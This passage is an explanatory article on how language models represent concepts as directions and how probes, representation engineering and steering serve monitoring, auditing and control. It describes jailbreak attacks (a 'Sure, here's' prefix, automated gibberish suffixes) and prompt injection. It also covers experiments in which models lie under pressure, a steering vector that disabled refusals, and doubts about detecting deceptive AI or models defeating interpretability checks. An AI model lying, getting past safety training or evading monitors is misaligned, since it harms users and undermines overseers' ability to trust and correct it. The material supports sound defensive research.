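# Using language model representations of meaning for auditing, safety and control

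## How language models represent meaning as positions and directions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing a probability for every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build their answers by choosing one likely word after another. To compute the probabilities, the model performs a long calculation on lists of numbers. Passages about similar things tend to produce similar lists, and some concepts, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes, correspond to a fairly constant shift in the numbers. This pattern of distances and directions is the model's semantic geometry.

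People who work on AI safety care about this geometry because they can measure it and alter it while the model runs. That might let them detect a dangerous request from the model's internal activity, look for hidden faults before a release, or influence what the model writes without retraining it, which is often all that "control" means in this field. Most of this work needs white-box access, meaning the ability to see the model's internals, rather than black-box access, which shows only its answers.

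### From a sentence to the next word

A language model given the fragment "Long live the" first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then retrieves a list of numbers for each token from its embedding matrix, a table with one list for every token in the model's vocabulary. LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. In its 7-billion-parameter version, each list is 4,096 numbers long.

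The lists then go through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer carries out an attention step, which brings in information from the earlier tokens, and then runs the result through a small neural network. It adds both results to the list that came in:

new list = old list + attention result + network result

After a few layers, the list at "the" therefore also depends on "Long" and "live". The list at a given token after a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. To represent a whole sentence with a single activation, researchers often use the one at its last token, because everything earlier in the text can influence it. For example, *Meandering on Manifolds*, from the AI company Goodfire, ran short stories through the model Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activation at the end of each sentence to track how the story's emotional tone changed.

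At the top of the stack the model turns its final activation into a prediction. It holds a second list for every word in the vocabulary, an output vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the rule as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where x is the text so far, λ(x) the final activation, y a candidate next word and γ(y) that word's output vector. The better the activation lines up with a word's vector, the more probable the word. For "Long live the", LLaMA-2 ranks "king" first.

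The embedding matrix is fixed once training ends, and the model uses it to process every text. Activations exist only while the model runs and differ from text to text. Researchers study the geometry of both.

### Vectors, projections and a kind-cruel axis

A vector is a list of numbers. One can draw a vector of two numbers as a point on paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. One cannot draw a vector of 4,096 numbers, but the same arithmetic applies. The dot product of two vectors, a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. The length of a vector, |a|, is the square root of a · a. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

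A direction is a vector of length 1, so only its orientation matters. The projection of a vector a onto a direction d is a · d, which measures how far a extends along d. A subspace is the set of points you can reach by scaling and adding a few directions, which is a line for one direction and a plane for two.

In an example with invented coordinates, "kind" is at (5, 7), "cruel" at (8, 3), "nurse" at (2, 4) and "tyrant" at (5, 2). Subtracting "cruel" from "kind" gives (−3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the direction of the kind-cruel axis, d = (−0.6, 0.8). The projection of "nurse" onto this axis is (−0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 4) = 2.0.

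| Word | Position | Projection on d | Cosine similarity with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | (5, 7) | 2.6 | 0.30 |
| nurse | (2, 4) | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| tyrant | (5, 2) | −1.4 | −0.26 |
| cruel | (8, 3) | −2.4 | −0.28 |

"Nurse" falls on the kind side and "tyrant" on the cruel side, although neither word was used to define the axis. "Kind" has the largest projection, but "nurse" has the largest cosine because its arrow is shorter. Adding 5d to "tyrant" moves it to (2, 6), where its projection is 3.6, well into the kind side.

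In a real model a single pair of opposites gives a poor axis, since "kind" and "cruel" differ in other ways too, such as how often people use them. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, therefore took ten pairs of antonyms for each axis, computed the difference within each pair, scaled every difference to length 1 and averaged them. They built 28 axes in this way from the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 models and measured the cosine similarity of 301 words with each axis. Then they compared the scores with a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated the same words. The correlations ran from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. That is a strong match for two such different instruments, though at the lower end an axis leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. (Both sets of scores also collapse largely into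 three underlying dimensions.)

### Closeness is one thing, direction another

In the invented example, "kind" and "cruel" have a cosine similarity of 0.83, which would make them near neighbours, yet they sit at opposite ends of the axis. This is possible because cosine similarity compares the words as wholes, while their positions on the axis reflect only one respect in which they differ.

Real models also place opposites close together, because they learn from word patterns and opposites turn up in the same kinds of sentence. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared the cosine similarities of synonyms, antonyms and random words at the embedding, middle and final layers. In Pythia, a family of open research models, it found a modest gap between synonyms and antonyms at the embedding layer and none at the middle or final layer. The models received the words without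 any surrounding sentence, which probably made the task harder.

So a search for activations near those of a known harmful request finds texts on the same subject, which may include a warning against the act. A direction can in principle separate the request from the warning. To find such a direction, researchers usually need contrast pairs, which are texts that differ mainly in the concept at issue, like "kind" and "cruel" above.

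### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the vectors of an early neural language model, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding a male-to-female vector to "king" gives a point near "queen". This arithmetic fails for many analogies. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on a larger and more varied one.

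The current form of the claim dates from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Park and colleagues pointed out that people meant at least three things by it:

- The differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along one line.
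- A linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can measure the concept.
- Adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proves that, under certain assumptions, three ways of representing a concept as a direction are linked. Differences between matched words share the direction, a linear probe can detect the concept, and adding a vector to the model's activations can change the concept in its output. The paper tested LLaMA-2 on 27 concepts, including verb forms, capital letters and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its parts, the differences within matched pairs lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. A French-to-Spanish direction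 computed from pairs of single words also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not, as expected. When a male-to-female vector was added to the activation for "Long live the", "Queen" became more likely than "king" at a strength of 0.1. At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely next words.

Their paper also warns that cosine similarity depends on the coordinates, which training does not determine. If the four positions in the table were output vectors, we could double the first coordinate of every word and halve the first coordinate of every activation without changing any dot product between an activation and a word. The model would make exactly the same predictions, but the cosine similarity of "kind" and "cruel" would rise from 0.83 to 0.91. Park and colleagues responded by choosing coordinates in which concepts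 that can vary independently, such as language and sex, are orthogonal. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried this adjustment on their own axes, it lowered the average agreement with human ratings by about 20%. There seems to be no neutral way to measure similarity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

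Orthogonality is weak evidence because two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park and coauthors, later extended the theory to concepts that have no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes both this paper and the earlier one, arguing that the orthogonality they report appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The "queen" experiment is better evidence, since a random vector is unlikely to produce that particular change.

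The large number of nearly orthogonal directions also explains how a model could store so many concepts in a few thousand numbers. According to the mathematical analysis in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model stores and recovers every feature linearly.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives one explanation of why training produces directions. It proves that, in a simplified model of language, learning the right probabilities for the next word is enough to force a linear structure. The proof covers the last step before the prediction, while the evidence for earlier layers is experimental and patchier. Lee and colleagues cite work by Jack Merullo and coauthors, who found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in training text,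 such as countries and capitals, but none for pairs that occur together less often, such as companies and their chief executives.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. When Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small model of the board game Othello, the probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers had the probes distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead. The model had represented the information linearly all along, but in terms that a human observer would not have tried first.

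Not every concept is represented as a direction. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak version, that some are, can't be refuted because any failed case can be treated as an exception. Anyone who relies on a concept direction would do well to follow Lee and colleagues' suggestion to name the model, layer, concept and data, and to state how much error is tolerable. They also ask researchers to say whether they claim only that the activation contains the information or that the model's later computation uses it, since a probe can support the first claim but the second requires an intervention.

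### Subspaces for topics, and a first guardrail

Hernandez and Andreas, in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, found that ELMo and BERT, two older language models, encode grammatical features such as tense and number in low-dimensional subspaces. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found a similar pattern for subject matter. In the activations of 11 language models across six scientific topics, high-level meaning consistently occupied low-dimensional subspaces, in which the topics were linearly separable.

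Two groups of activations are linearly separable when a flat boundary divides them. This means that there is a vector w and a number b such that w · h + b is positive for every activation h in one group and negative for every activation in the other. In the table above, w = d and b = 0 separate "kind" and "nurse" from "cruel" and "tyrant". This condition is easy to meet by chance in 4,096 dimensions, where a flat boundary can divide a few thousand points under almost any labeling. Chance separation becomes less likely as the number of dimensions shrinks, which is why the low dimension of the subspaces matters.

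Saglam and colleagues found that separability also increased under prompts that called for structured reasoning or aligned behaviour, even when the surface content stayed the same. This is evidence against attributing the result only to the different words used in texts on different sciences. Separability also increased in the deeper layers. By contrast, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that middle layers often give richer representations than the last, and most of the experiments that Lee and colleagues review also found the clearest concept directions in the middle layers. The studies measure different things, so their results need not conflict, but they give no general rule for choosing a layer.

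Saglam and colleagues then used the geometry to build a guardrail, a component that blocks malicious input, by training a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) on final-layer activations. The guardrail substantially raised the refusal rate on malicious queries and on prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in the text a model processes), including ones that had got past both the model's safety training and external text filters. The final-layer activations evidently carry information about malice that those defences miss. That information may not lie along a single direction, since a multilayer perceptron can draw curved boundaries. A guardrail that refuses more attacks may also refuse more harmless requests, so evaluating it requires measuring both refusal rates.

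### Monitoring, auditing and steering

That guardrail is an example of monitoring, in which a system checks each input or output during use and raises an alarm or blocks it. Speed and cost matter a great deal in monitoring. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) breaks down the total delay with external filters into the time to filter the prompt, run the model and filter the response, plus two trips across the network. A probe, by contrast, uses activations that the model has to compute anyway.

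An audit examines a model as a whole, usually before release or after someone has altered it. The auditor might measure where the names of occupations or nationalities fall on a kind-cruel axis, or compare a concept's direction before and after further training. Speed matters less than in monitoring, but the auditor often does not know which concept to look for.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs to change its output, as Park and colleagues did when they turned "king" into "queen". Steering has the strictest requirements for a direction, because any other concept mixed into the direction can also affect the output. To borrow their example, if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could also use maleness as a clue. The probe might still work well as a monitor on similar texts, but adding its vector to an activation to get French output could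 also turn the people in the text into men.

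## The case made by Zou et al. in 2023 for reading and changing concepts inside a model

Most of the directions described so far represent fairly simple concepts, such as language, sex or kindness. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to honesty, harmfulness, power-seeking and other concepts that matter for safety. They divided the approach into reading, which means finding a concept in a model's activations, and control, which is mainly steering.

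The argument for using this in safety work has four premises:

1. Researchers can find concepts that matter for safety in a model's activations.
2. Reading those activations reveals something that the model's output does not.
3. Changing the activations changes the model's behaviour at a tolerable cost to everything else.
4. All this still works on new kinds of input, and in models that may be deceiving the people who test them.

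Monitors and steering methods both have to work on inputs that nobody tried in advance, though a monitor doesn't have to change the model's behaviour and a steering method doesn't have to reveal anything new.

### From contrast pairs to a direction

The extraction method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), takes its name from brain scanning. A researcher first writes texts meant to bring out the concept. For truthfulness, the researcher puts questions and answers into a template that begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer" and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The next word would have to be a rating of the answer's truthfulness, so the activation at the last token should contain the information needed to produce that rating.

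Honesty is harder to present in this way because it is something a speaker does. The researcher therefore gives the model the same true statement after each of two opposite instructions. The first is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the second replaces "an honest" with "a dishonest". The researcher records the activation at every token of the statement, since a model playing a role has to maintain it from word to word.

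Each pair i now gives two activations from the same layer, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻. The researcher subtracts one from the other and scales the result to length 1:

Dᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / |hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻|

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the line along which these differences spread out most. It subtracts their average and finds the vector v of length 1 that maximizes the sum of (Dᵢ · v)². If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, subtracting the average would remove the direction the researcher wants. The paper's formula avoids this by flipping the sign of every second difference, which keeps the average near zero. Zou and colleagues call v the reading vector and typically compute it from 5 to 128 pairs.

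Suppose that a model's activations had only two numbers, and that it read four statements under both instructions:

| Statement | Told to be honest | Told to be dishonest | Difference | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (7, 4) | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (0, 2) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 4 | (6, 7) | (3, 3) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

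With the signs of statements 2 and 4 flipped, the scaled differences average zero, and 98% of their variation lies along v = (0.71, 0.71). The researcher reads an activation h by computing its projection h · v. The honest activations score between 6.4 and 9.2 and the dishonest ones between 1.4 and 4.2, so a threshold of 5.3 separates them. A new text with the activation (3, 2) scores 3.5, which is on the dishonest side.

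The same vector can serve for control, in three ways:

- Addition: h′ = h + cv, where c sets the strength and a negative c suppresses the concept.
- Conditional addition: h′ = h + c · sign(h · v) v, which pushes an activation further in the direction it already leans.
- Ablation: h′ = h − (h · v) v, which removes whatever lies along v.

Adding 4v to the new text's activation moves it to about (5.8, 4.8) and raises its score to 7.5, which is among the honest scores. Ablation moves the activation to (0.5, −0.5), which scores 0. In this example, 0 is lower than all the dishonest scores, so removing the direction does not make the activation neutral. Conditional addition has a similar weakness because it works as intended only if 0 falls between the two groups' scores.

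For concepts such as truthfulness, the paper paired unlabelled texts at random, and so describes the method as unsupervised. The method still needs a few labelled examples to decide which end of the line means "true" and which layer to read. With so few texts, PCA can also pick out a superficial feature that varies among them. The paper gives this as the reason a small fraction of runs scored well below the average.

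### Reading truth and honesty

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In its usual multiple-choice form, a model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Zou and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-Chat's score under this method with its scores under two others. In one, they asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each option in words. In the other, they projected the model's activations onto a truthfulness direction, which they computed from three different sets of examples. One set contained only five examples, all written by a model.

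| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Likeliest option | Model's own ratings | Reading of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The three sets of examples gave similar results, which is good evidence that the direction does not depend on one dataset. The paper attributes the low scores in the first column largely to dishonesty. It defines a truthful model as one that avoids asserting falsehoods and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes, and concludes that these models often had the right answer but gave another. A more mundane explanation is that the usual score measures how likely a piece of text is, and popular misconceptions are likely text. Asking the 70-billion-parameter model for ratings closed about three-quarters of the gap between the usual score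 and the score from its activations. For the 13-billion model, the activations added at most four points to the ratings. Only the smallest model's activations revealed much that a direct question did not.

The choice of token also made a large difference to accuracy. When the user's message suggested an answer ("I think the answer is …"), accuracy based on the 13-billion-parameter model's own ratings fell from 50.3% to 39.5%. Accuracy based on a reading at the last token, the paper's default, fell from 49.7% to 37.8%, but it stayed at 50.6% when the reading was taken at the middle token of the word "truthfulness" in the template.

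The honesty direction distinguished new examples of the two instructions with more than 90% accuracy. Since the statements were identical, the direction may reflect the instruction to play a liar as much as lying itself. Zou and colleagues therefore tried it where nobody had told the model to lie. They made a lie detector by adding up the scores from 20 middle layers at each token. They then applied it to invented situations, using a version of the open chatbot Vicuna without the usual safety training. In one, a student with a D− has destroyed the teacher's gradebook and must now report the grade. The model answered truthfully at first. When the user added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector's signal rose.

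The detector also responded to phrases in which the model merely discussed lying, such as "too high that it would raise suspicion". A similar indicator for immorality responded to "use the gun" in a harmless answer. The paper presents these as illustrations, without an error rate, and leaves a full evaluation of lie detection to later work.

### Harmful requests that get past a model's training

The best evidence that activations reveal something the output does not comes from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Zou and colleagues used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to extract a harmfulness direction from Vicuna-13B. It separated new harmful and harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then added to the instructions either a request to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or a string of near-gibberish that an automated search had found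 to be an effective attack. Vicuna refused only 65% of the harmful instructions with the first attack and 16% with the second, but the direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. The attacks evidently did not work by making the model represent the harmful requests as harmless.

A separate program that reads the prompt might have caught the same requests, so this does not show that activations are the best place to look. It does show that a model's compliance is a poor guide to what its activations contain. (McNair Shah and colleagues took the question further in 2025 with 55 kinds of harmful content.)

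Conditional addition of the harmfulness direction then restored most of the refusals. The researchers measured its effect on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful:

| Attack | Harmful refused, before → after | Harmless followed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% → 99% | 94% → 88% |
| "Sure, here's" | 65% → 84% | 98% → 96% |
| Near-gibberish suffix | 16% → 83% | 98% → 92% |

When the model was not under attack, the intervention did not make it safer and raised the share of harmless instructions it failed to follow from 6% to 12%. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on how often attacks occur.

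### Changing behaviour, and what it costs

On TruthfulQA, adding the honesty reading vector to the activations raised the 13-billion-parameter model's usual score from 35.9% to 42.4%. A contrast vector, which is the difference between the activations under "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", is computed and added separately for each question. This method reached 54.0%, close to the score of GPT-4, a far larger model, but took more than three times the computation. Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) trains small additional weight matrices to produce much the same shift permanently. It reached 47.5% with almost no extra computation per answer. All three methods beat a prompt telling the model to be truthful, which did not help. The contrast vector's score was only about four points higher than the same model achieved when prompted to rate the options.

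In some of their other experiments, Zou et al. checked whether changing a concept harmed the model's other abilities. Subtracting a direction for memorized text cut the share of famous quotations that a LLaMA-2 model completed word for word from 89% to as little as 38%, while its accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had little effect, so the result did not come from disturbing the model at random. In text-based adventure games, LoRRA lowered the models' scores for immoral and power-seeking acts by about 4–7% and left their game scores roughly unchanged.

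LLaMA-2-Chat-13B refused all 500 harmful instructions in a test set. When Zou et al. added a happiness direction to its activations, it complied with every one, while adding a sadness direction made no difference. Someone trying only to make a chatbot more cheerful could have disabled its refusals by accident. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), gives a reason to expect such side effects. If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition), its concept directions overlap, and a change along one can alter others. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues add that several interventions at once may strengthen or cancel one another.

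### Does the model use the direction?

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction. Accuracy on new examples shows that the direction correlates with the concept. Adding or subtracting the direction tests whether it can change the model's output. Removing it and measuring the loss of performance tests whether it is necessary. Restoring it after removing everything else about the concept tests whether it is sufficient.

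Zou et al. ran the first three tests on utility, which here means how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. They used LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. To test for causation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They then used a sentiment classifier to check which continuation was more positive.

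Five ways of computing the direction gave very different results. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, predicted utility most accurately, but adding its direction to the activations barely changed the output, so accuracy alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a direction for steering. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gave a direction that predicted and steered well, but removing it did not noticeably lower accuracy. PCA did well on all three tests. The best method overall was the simplest use of labels, subtracting the average activation for unpleasant scenarios from the average for pleasant ones.

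Of the four premises, the 2023 evidence best supports the claim that researchers can find the concepts, though accuracy varied from 72.5% for power to 92.6% for probability. The jailbreak results support the claim that activations reveal more than the output, at least for harmful requests. The control experiments show that behaviour can change a great deal, but they measure side effects on only a few selected tasks.

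Several directions also worked on new material. One computed from famous quotations detected famous opening lines of books, and one computed from racial stereotypes reduced assumptions about gender and occupation. Zou et al. did not test a model that was trying to deceive its examiners. The models that lied did so because the researchers had told them to or had given them a scenario that encouraged lying, and none had been trained to hide anything from a detector.

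### Top-down and bottom-up

In 2023 most attempts to understand the inside of language models were called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers using this approach work from the bottom up, trying to reverse-engineer a model into circuits, which are groups of connected components that together carry out a step of the computation. Zou and colleagues work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across a whole layer. They compare the two approaches to rival schools in neuroscience, one of which explains thought by the connections between individual neurons and the other by the joint activity of large populations of neurons.

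The best argument Zou et al. make is that complex systems are often better explained at a higher level than that of their smallest parts. In principle one could derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a computer program from its assembly code, but this is seldom useful. They add that finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work, and that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that gives every part a fixed job. They still support studying circuits, and write that research should proceed both from the top down and from the bottom up.

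Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the best case for working from the bottom up in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. An advanced chatbot probably has many concepts about how its words affect the user's beliefs, and most of them are harmless or useful. Finding that one of these is active doesn't tell an examiner whether the model is manipulating someone or choosing a tactful phrase. To find out, the examiner may have to trace how later layers use the concept. Tracing circuits could also let the examiner distinguish representations that look alike but serve different purposes.

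Circuits have been disappointing so far. Shah and colleagues report that they tend to be messy and often fail to reproduce the model's behaviour faithfully. In one large model, Chinchilla, researchers found only part of a circuit after considerable effort. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, citing slow progress by itself and others. It now advises researchers to try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before more complicated methods. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet notices that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

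That counts in favour of the tools Zou and colleagues promoted, but it does not settle the theoretical dispute, since a tool can be useful without explaining how the model works.

### What Google DeepMind expects from interpretability

Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, and his colleagues think interpretability could strengthen other safeguards, chiefly good oversight during training and monitoring afterwards. They hope it will one day expose a misaligned model (one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions) even if the model behaves well in tests. It might also show whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer, and give human or AI overseers more information. In 2025 they judged that the research was "still quite nascent" and had not yet enabled applications like these.

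They rate each technique by how much confidence its conclusions deserve. Standard probes, which show only a correlation, and steering vectors are rated "low", while circuit analysis backed by causal tests is rated "medium". Steering vectors often work outside the context in which researchers computed them, but nobody yet understands well when they will.

Low confidence is enough for some jobs. A developer can use a probe, which takes little compute, as a first monitor and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more reliable one. Low-confidence methods can also suggest where to look for the cause of a failure, or which inputs might provoke one. Deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release would require high confidence, which Shah and colleagues consider very far off. They also warn against using an interpretability method as a training signal, because the model might learn to defeat it,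 and developers could then no longer trust the method as a check.

### Doubts about finding deception

Others have hoped for much more from interpretability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks. A common argument is that only interpretability can establish whether an AI is safe, because a deceptive AI could say whatever its examiners want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

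In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he no longer believes this. He leads the Google DeepMind team that changed course, though he wrote the post in a personal capacity. He thinks people who make the argument hold tests of a model's behaviour to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. Superposition and the errors of the best available tools already prevent very confident conclusions, even if no model tries to disguise its activations.

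Showing that deception is absent is also much harder than finding a sign of it. An examiner who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one, and Nanda asks whether being sure would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. One reader suggested running only the part of the model that people understand. Another answered that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they address.

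A reader asked Nanda whether representation engineering changed his forecast, citing probes that had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda replied that his forecast already allowed for such results. He would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models, though he thought this might be possible for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doubts that any other method will meet that standard either.

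He still wants developers to use interpretability alongside other imperfect safeguards, because when methods fail for different reasons, one is more likely to catch what another misses. In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more critical, arguing that other methods would probably do better at anything one might use interpretability for, especially countering deception.

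One reader who replied to Nanda gave a reason to doubt that conclusion. If a safe model and a dangerous one behaved identically in every test, further analysis of the results could not distinguish them, and an examiner would need evidence from inside the models. The reader conceded that such a case may never arise. If it does, the examiner will need a method that works on a model whose behaviour gives no hint of which examples to label as deceptive. The 2023 experiments did not include such a model.

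## The study by Shah et al. in 2025 of 55 kinds of harmful content

Zou and colleagues computed a single direction for harmful requests of every kind. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, McNair Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents different kinds of harm differently. They trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harmful request, including weapons, racial hate and employment scams, and found that nearly all the directions pointed the same way. They then steered the model along that common direction to make it comply with fewer attacks. This work is separate from the Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues.

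### Fifty-five probes

The 55 kinds of harm come from CatQA, a set of 550 questions from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024). They wrote the questions with the help of a language model that had no safety training. They took the 11 main categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta and divided each into five subcategories of ten questions. Some subcategories have mild names, such as tax planning and lobbying, but the questions under them are about abuses like hiding income or faking a grassroots movement.

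For each subcategory, McNair Shah and colleagues paired the ten questions with ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They ran both groups through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, and trained a linear probe at every layer. They trained most of the probes on the attention output alone, before the model adds it to the residual stream, its running list of numbers. They trained a smaller set on the residual stream itself. They repeated the main experiments on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a Chinese model of similar size.

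Each probe converts the weighted sum w · h + b into a score between 0 and 1, and Shah et al. treat the weight vector w as the direction for that subcategory. The 55 weight vectors at one layer span a space they call the harmfulness subspace, which could have anywhere from one to 55 dimensions.

### Effective rank

The team used singular value decomposition to count the dimensions that matter. It first finds the direction d of length 1 that maximizes the sum of the squared projections, (w₁ · d)² + (w₂ · d)² + … It then repeats this search among the directions at right angles to all those already found, until no dimensions remain. The sum for each direction is called its energy, and the energies add up to the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for a chosen share of the total energy, such as 95%.

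Suppose three probes had the weight vectors (7, 5, 5) for weapons, (5, 7, 5) for scams and (5, 5, 7) for hate. Each has a squared length of 99, so the total energy is 297. The best single direction is the diagonal (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and each vector's projection onto it is about 9.8.

| Directions used | Energy | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The diagonal | 289 | 97.3% |
| The diagonal and one more | 293 | 98.7% |
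| All three | 297 | 100% |

The effective rank is 1 at a 95% threshold and 3 at a 99% threshold. Everything that distinguishes weapons from scams and hate is in the last 2.7%.

In Llama, one direction accounted for 95% of the energy of the 55 probes in every layer but one. If the probes' weight vectors are about equally long, a typical one lies within roughly 13° of this direction, so the 55 probes are nearly the same classifier. The pattern in Qwen was much the same.

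The small remaining differences between the probes did not follow CatQA's main categories. The team grouped similar weight vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with those categories. The adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance, averaged 0.0003 over all layers and reached 0.072 at the best layer. So there was no sign that the ransomware probe was more similar to the spyware probe than to the tax planning probe.

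### What the accuracy figures mean

The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on test data and 0.65 on data from two other collections, HarmBench (a standard set of harmful requests) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In Qwen, the probes usually classified the mathematics problems as harmless, but their accuracy on HarmBench varied widely from layer to layer.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports steeper drops in performance for probes trained on the same Llama model, also with Alpaca as the harmless set. The probes scored above 99% on data like their training data. On HarmBench, they detected 29% of the requests after training on one harmful collection and 7.5% after training on another. Given these results, 0.65 is unsurprising, but it is poor for a tool meant to handle unfamiliar requests.

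The 0.90 accuracy also calls for some caution, because there was so little data to split. Holding out a fifth of the 20 prompts for a subcategory would leave four for testing, and a probe tested on four prompts can score only 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. Yet every reported accuracy is above 0.84, with little variation between subcategories. Either each figure averages many splits, or the test counted units smaller than prompts, most likely individual tokens. If tokens from the same prompt were in both the training and test sets, a probe could do well by recognizing the prompt, and 0.90 would overstate its accuracy on new questions of the same kind. The test on other collections doesn't have this weakness.

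### Could the harmless examples produce the alignment?

Each of the 55 probes compares one kind of harm with prompts from the same harmless source, which alone makes their directions more similar. The following calculation estimates how much more similar, and does not appear in any of the studies cited here.

The simplest direction for a subcategory c is the difference between its average activation, μ_c, and the harmless average, μ₀. Trained probes need not match this difference exactly. But Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found only 9° on average between it and a direction optimized to separate harmful from harmless prompts, in 12 small models. If μ̄ is the average over all 55 subcategories, then

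μ_c − μ₀ = (μ̄ − μ₀) + (μ_c − μ̄)

The first bracket is the same for every subcategory, and only the second depends on the kind of harm. In the three-vector example, suppose the harmless examples contribute a shared part of (4, 4, 4). Subtracting it leaves (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). The diagonal's share of the energy falls from 97% to 76%, and the effective rank at 95% rises from 1 to 3.

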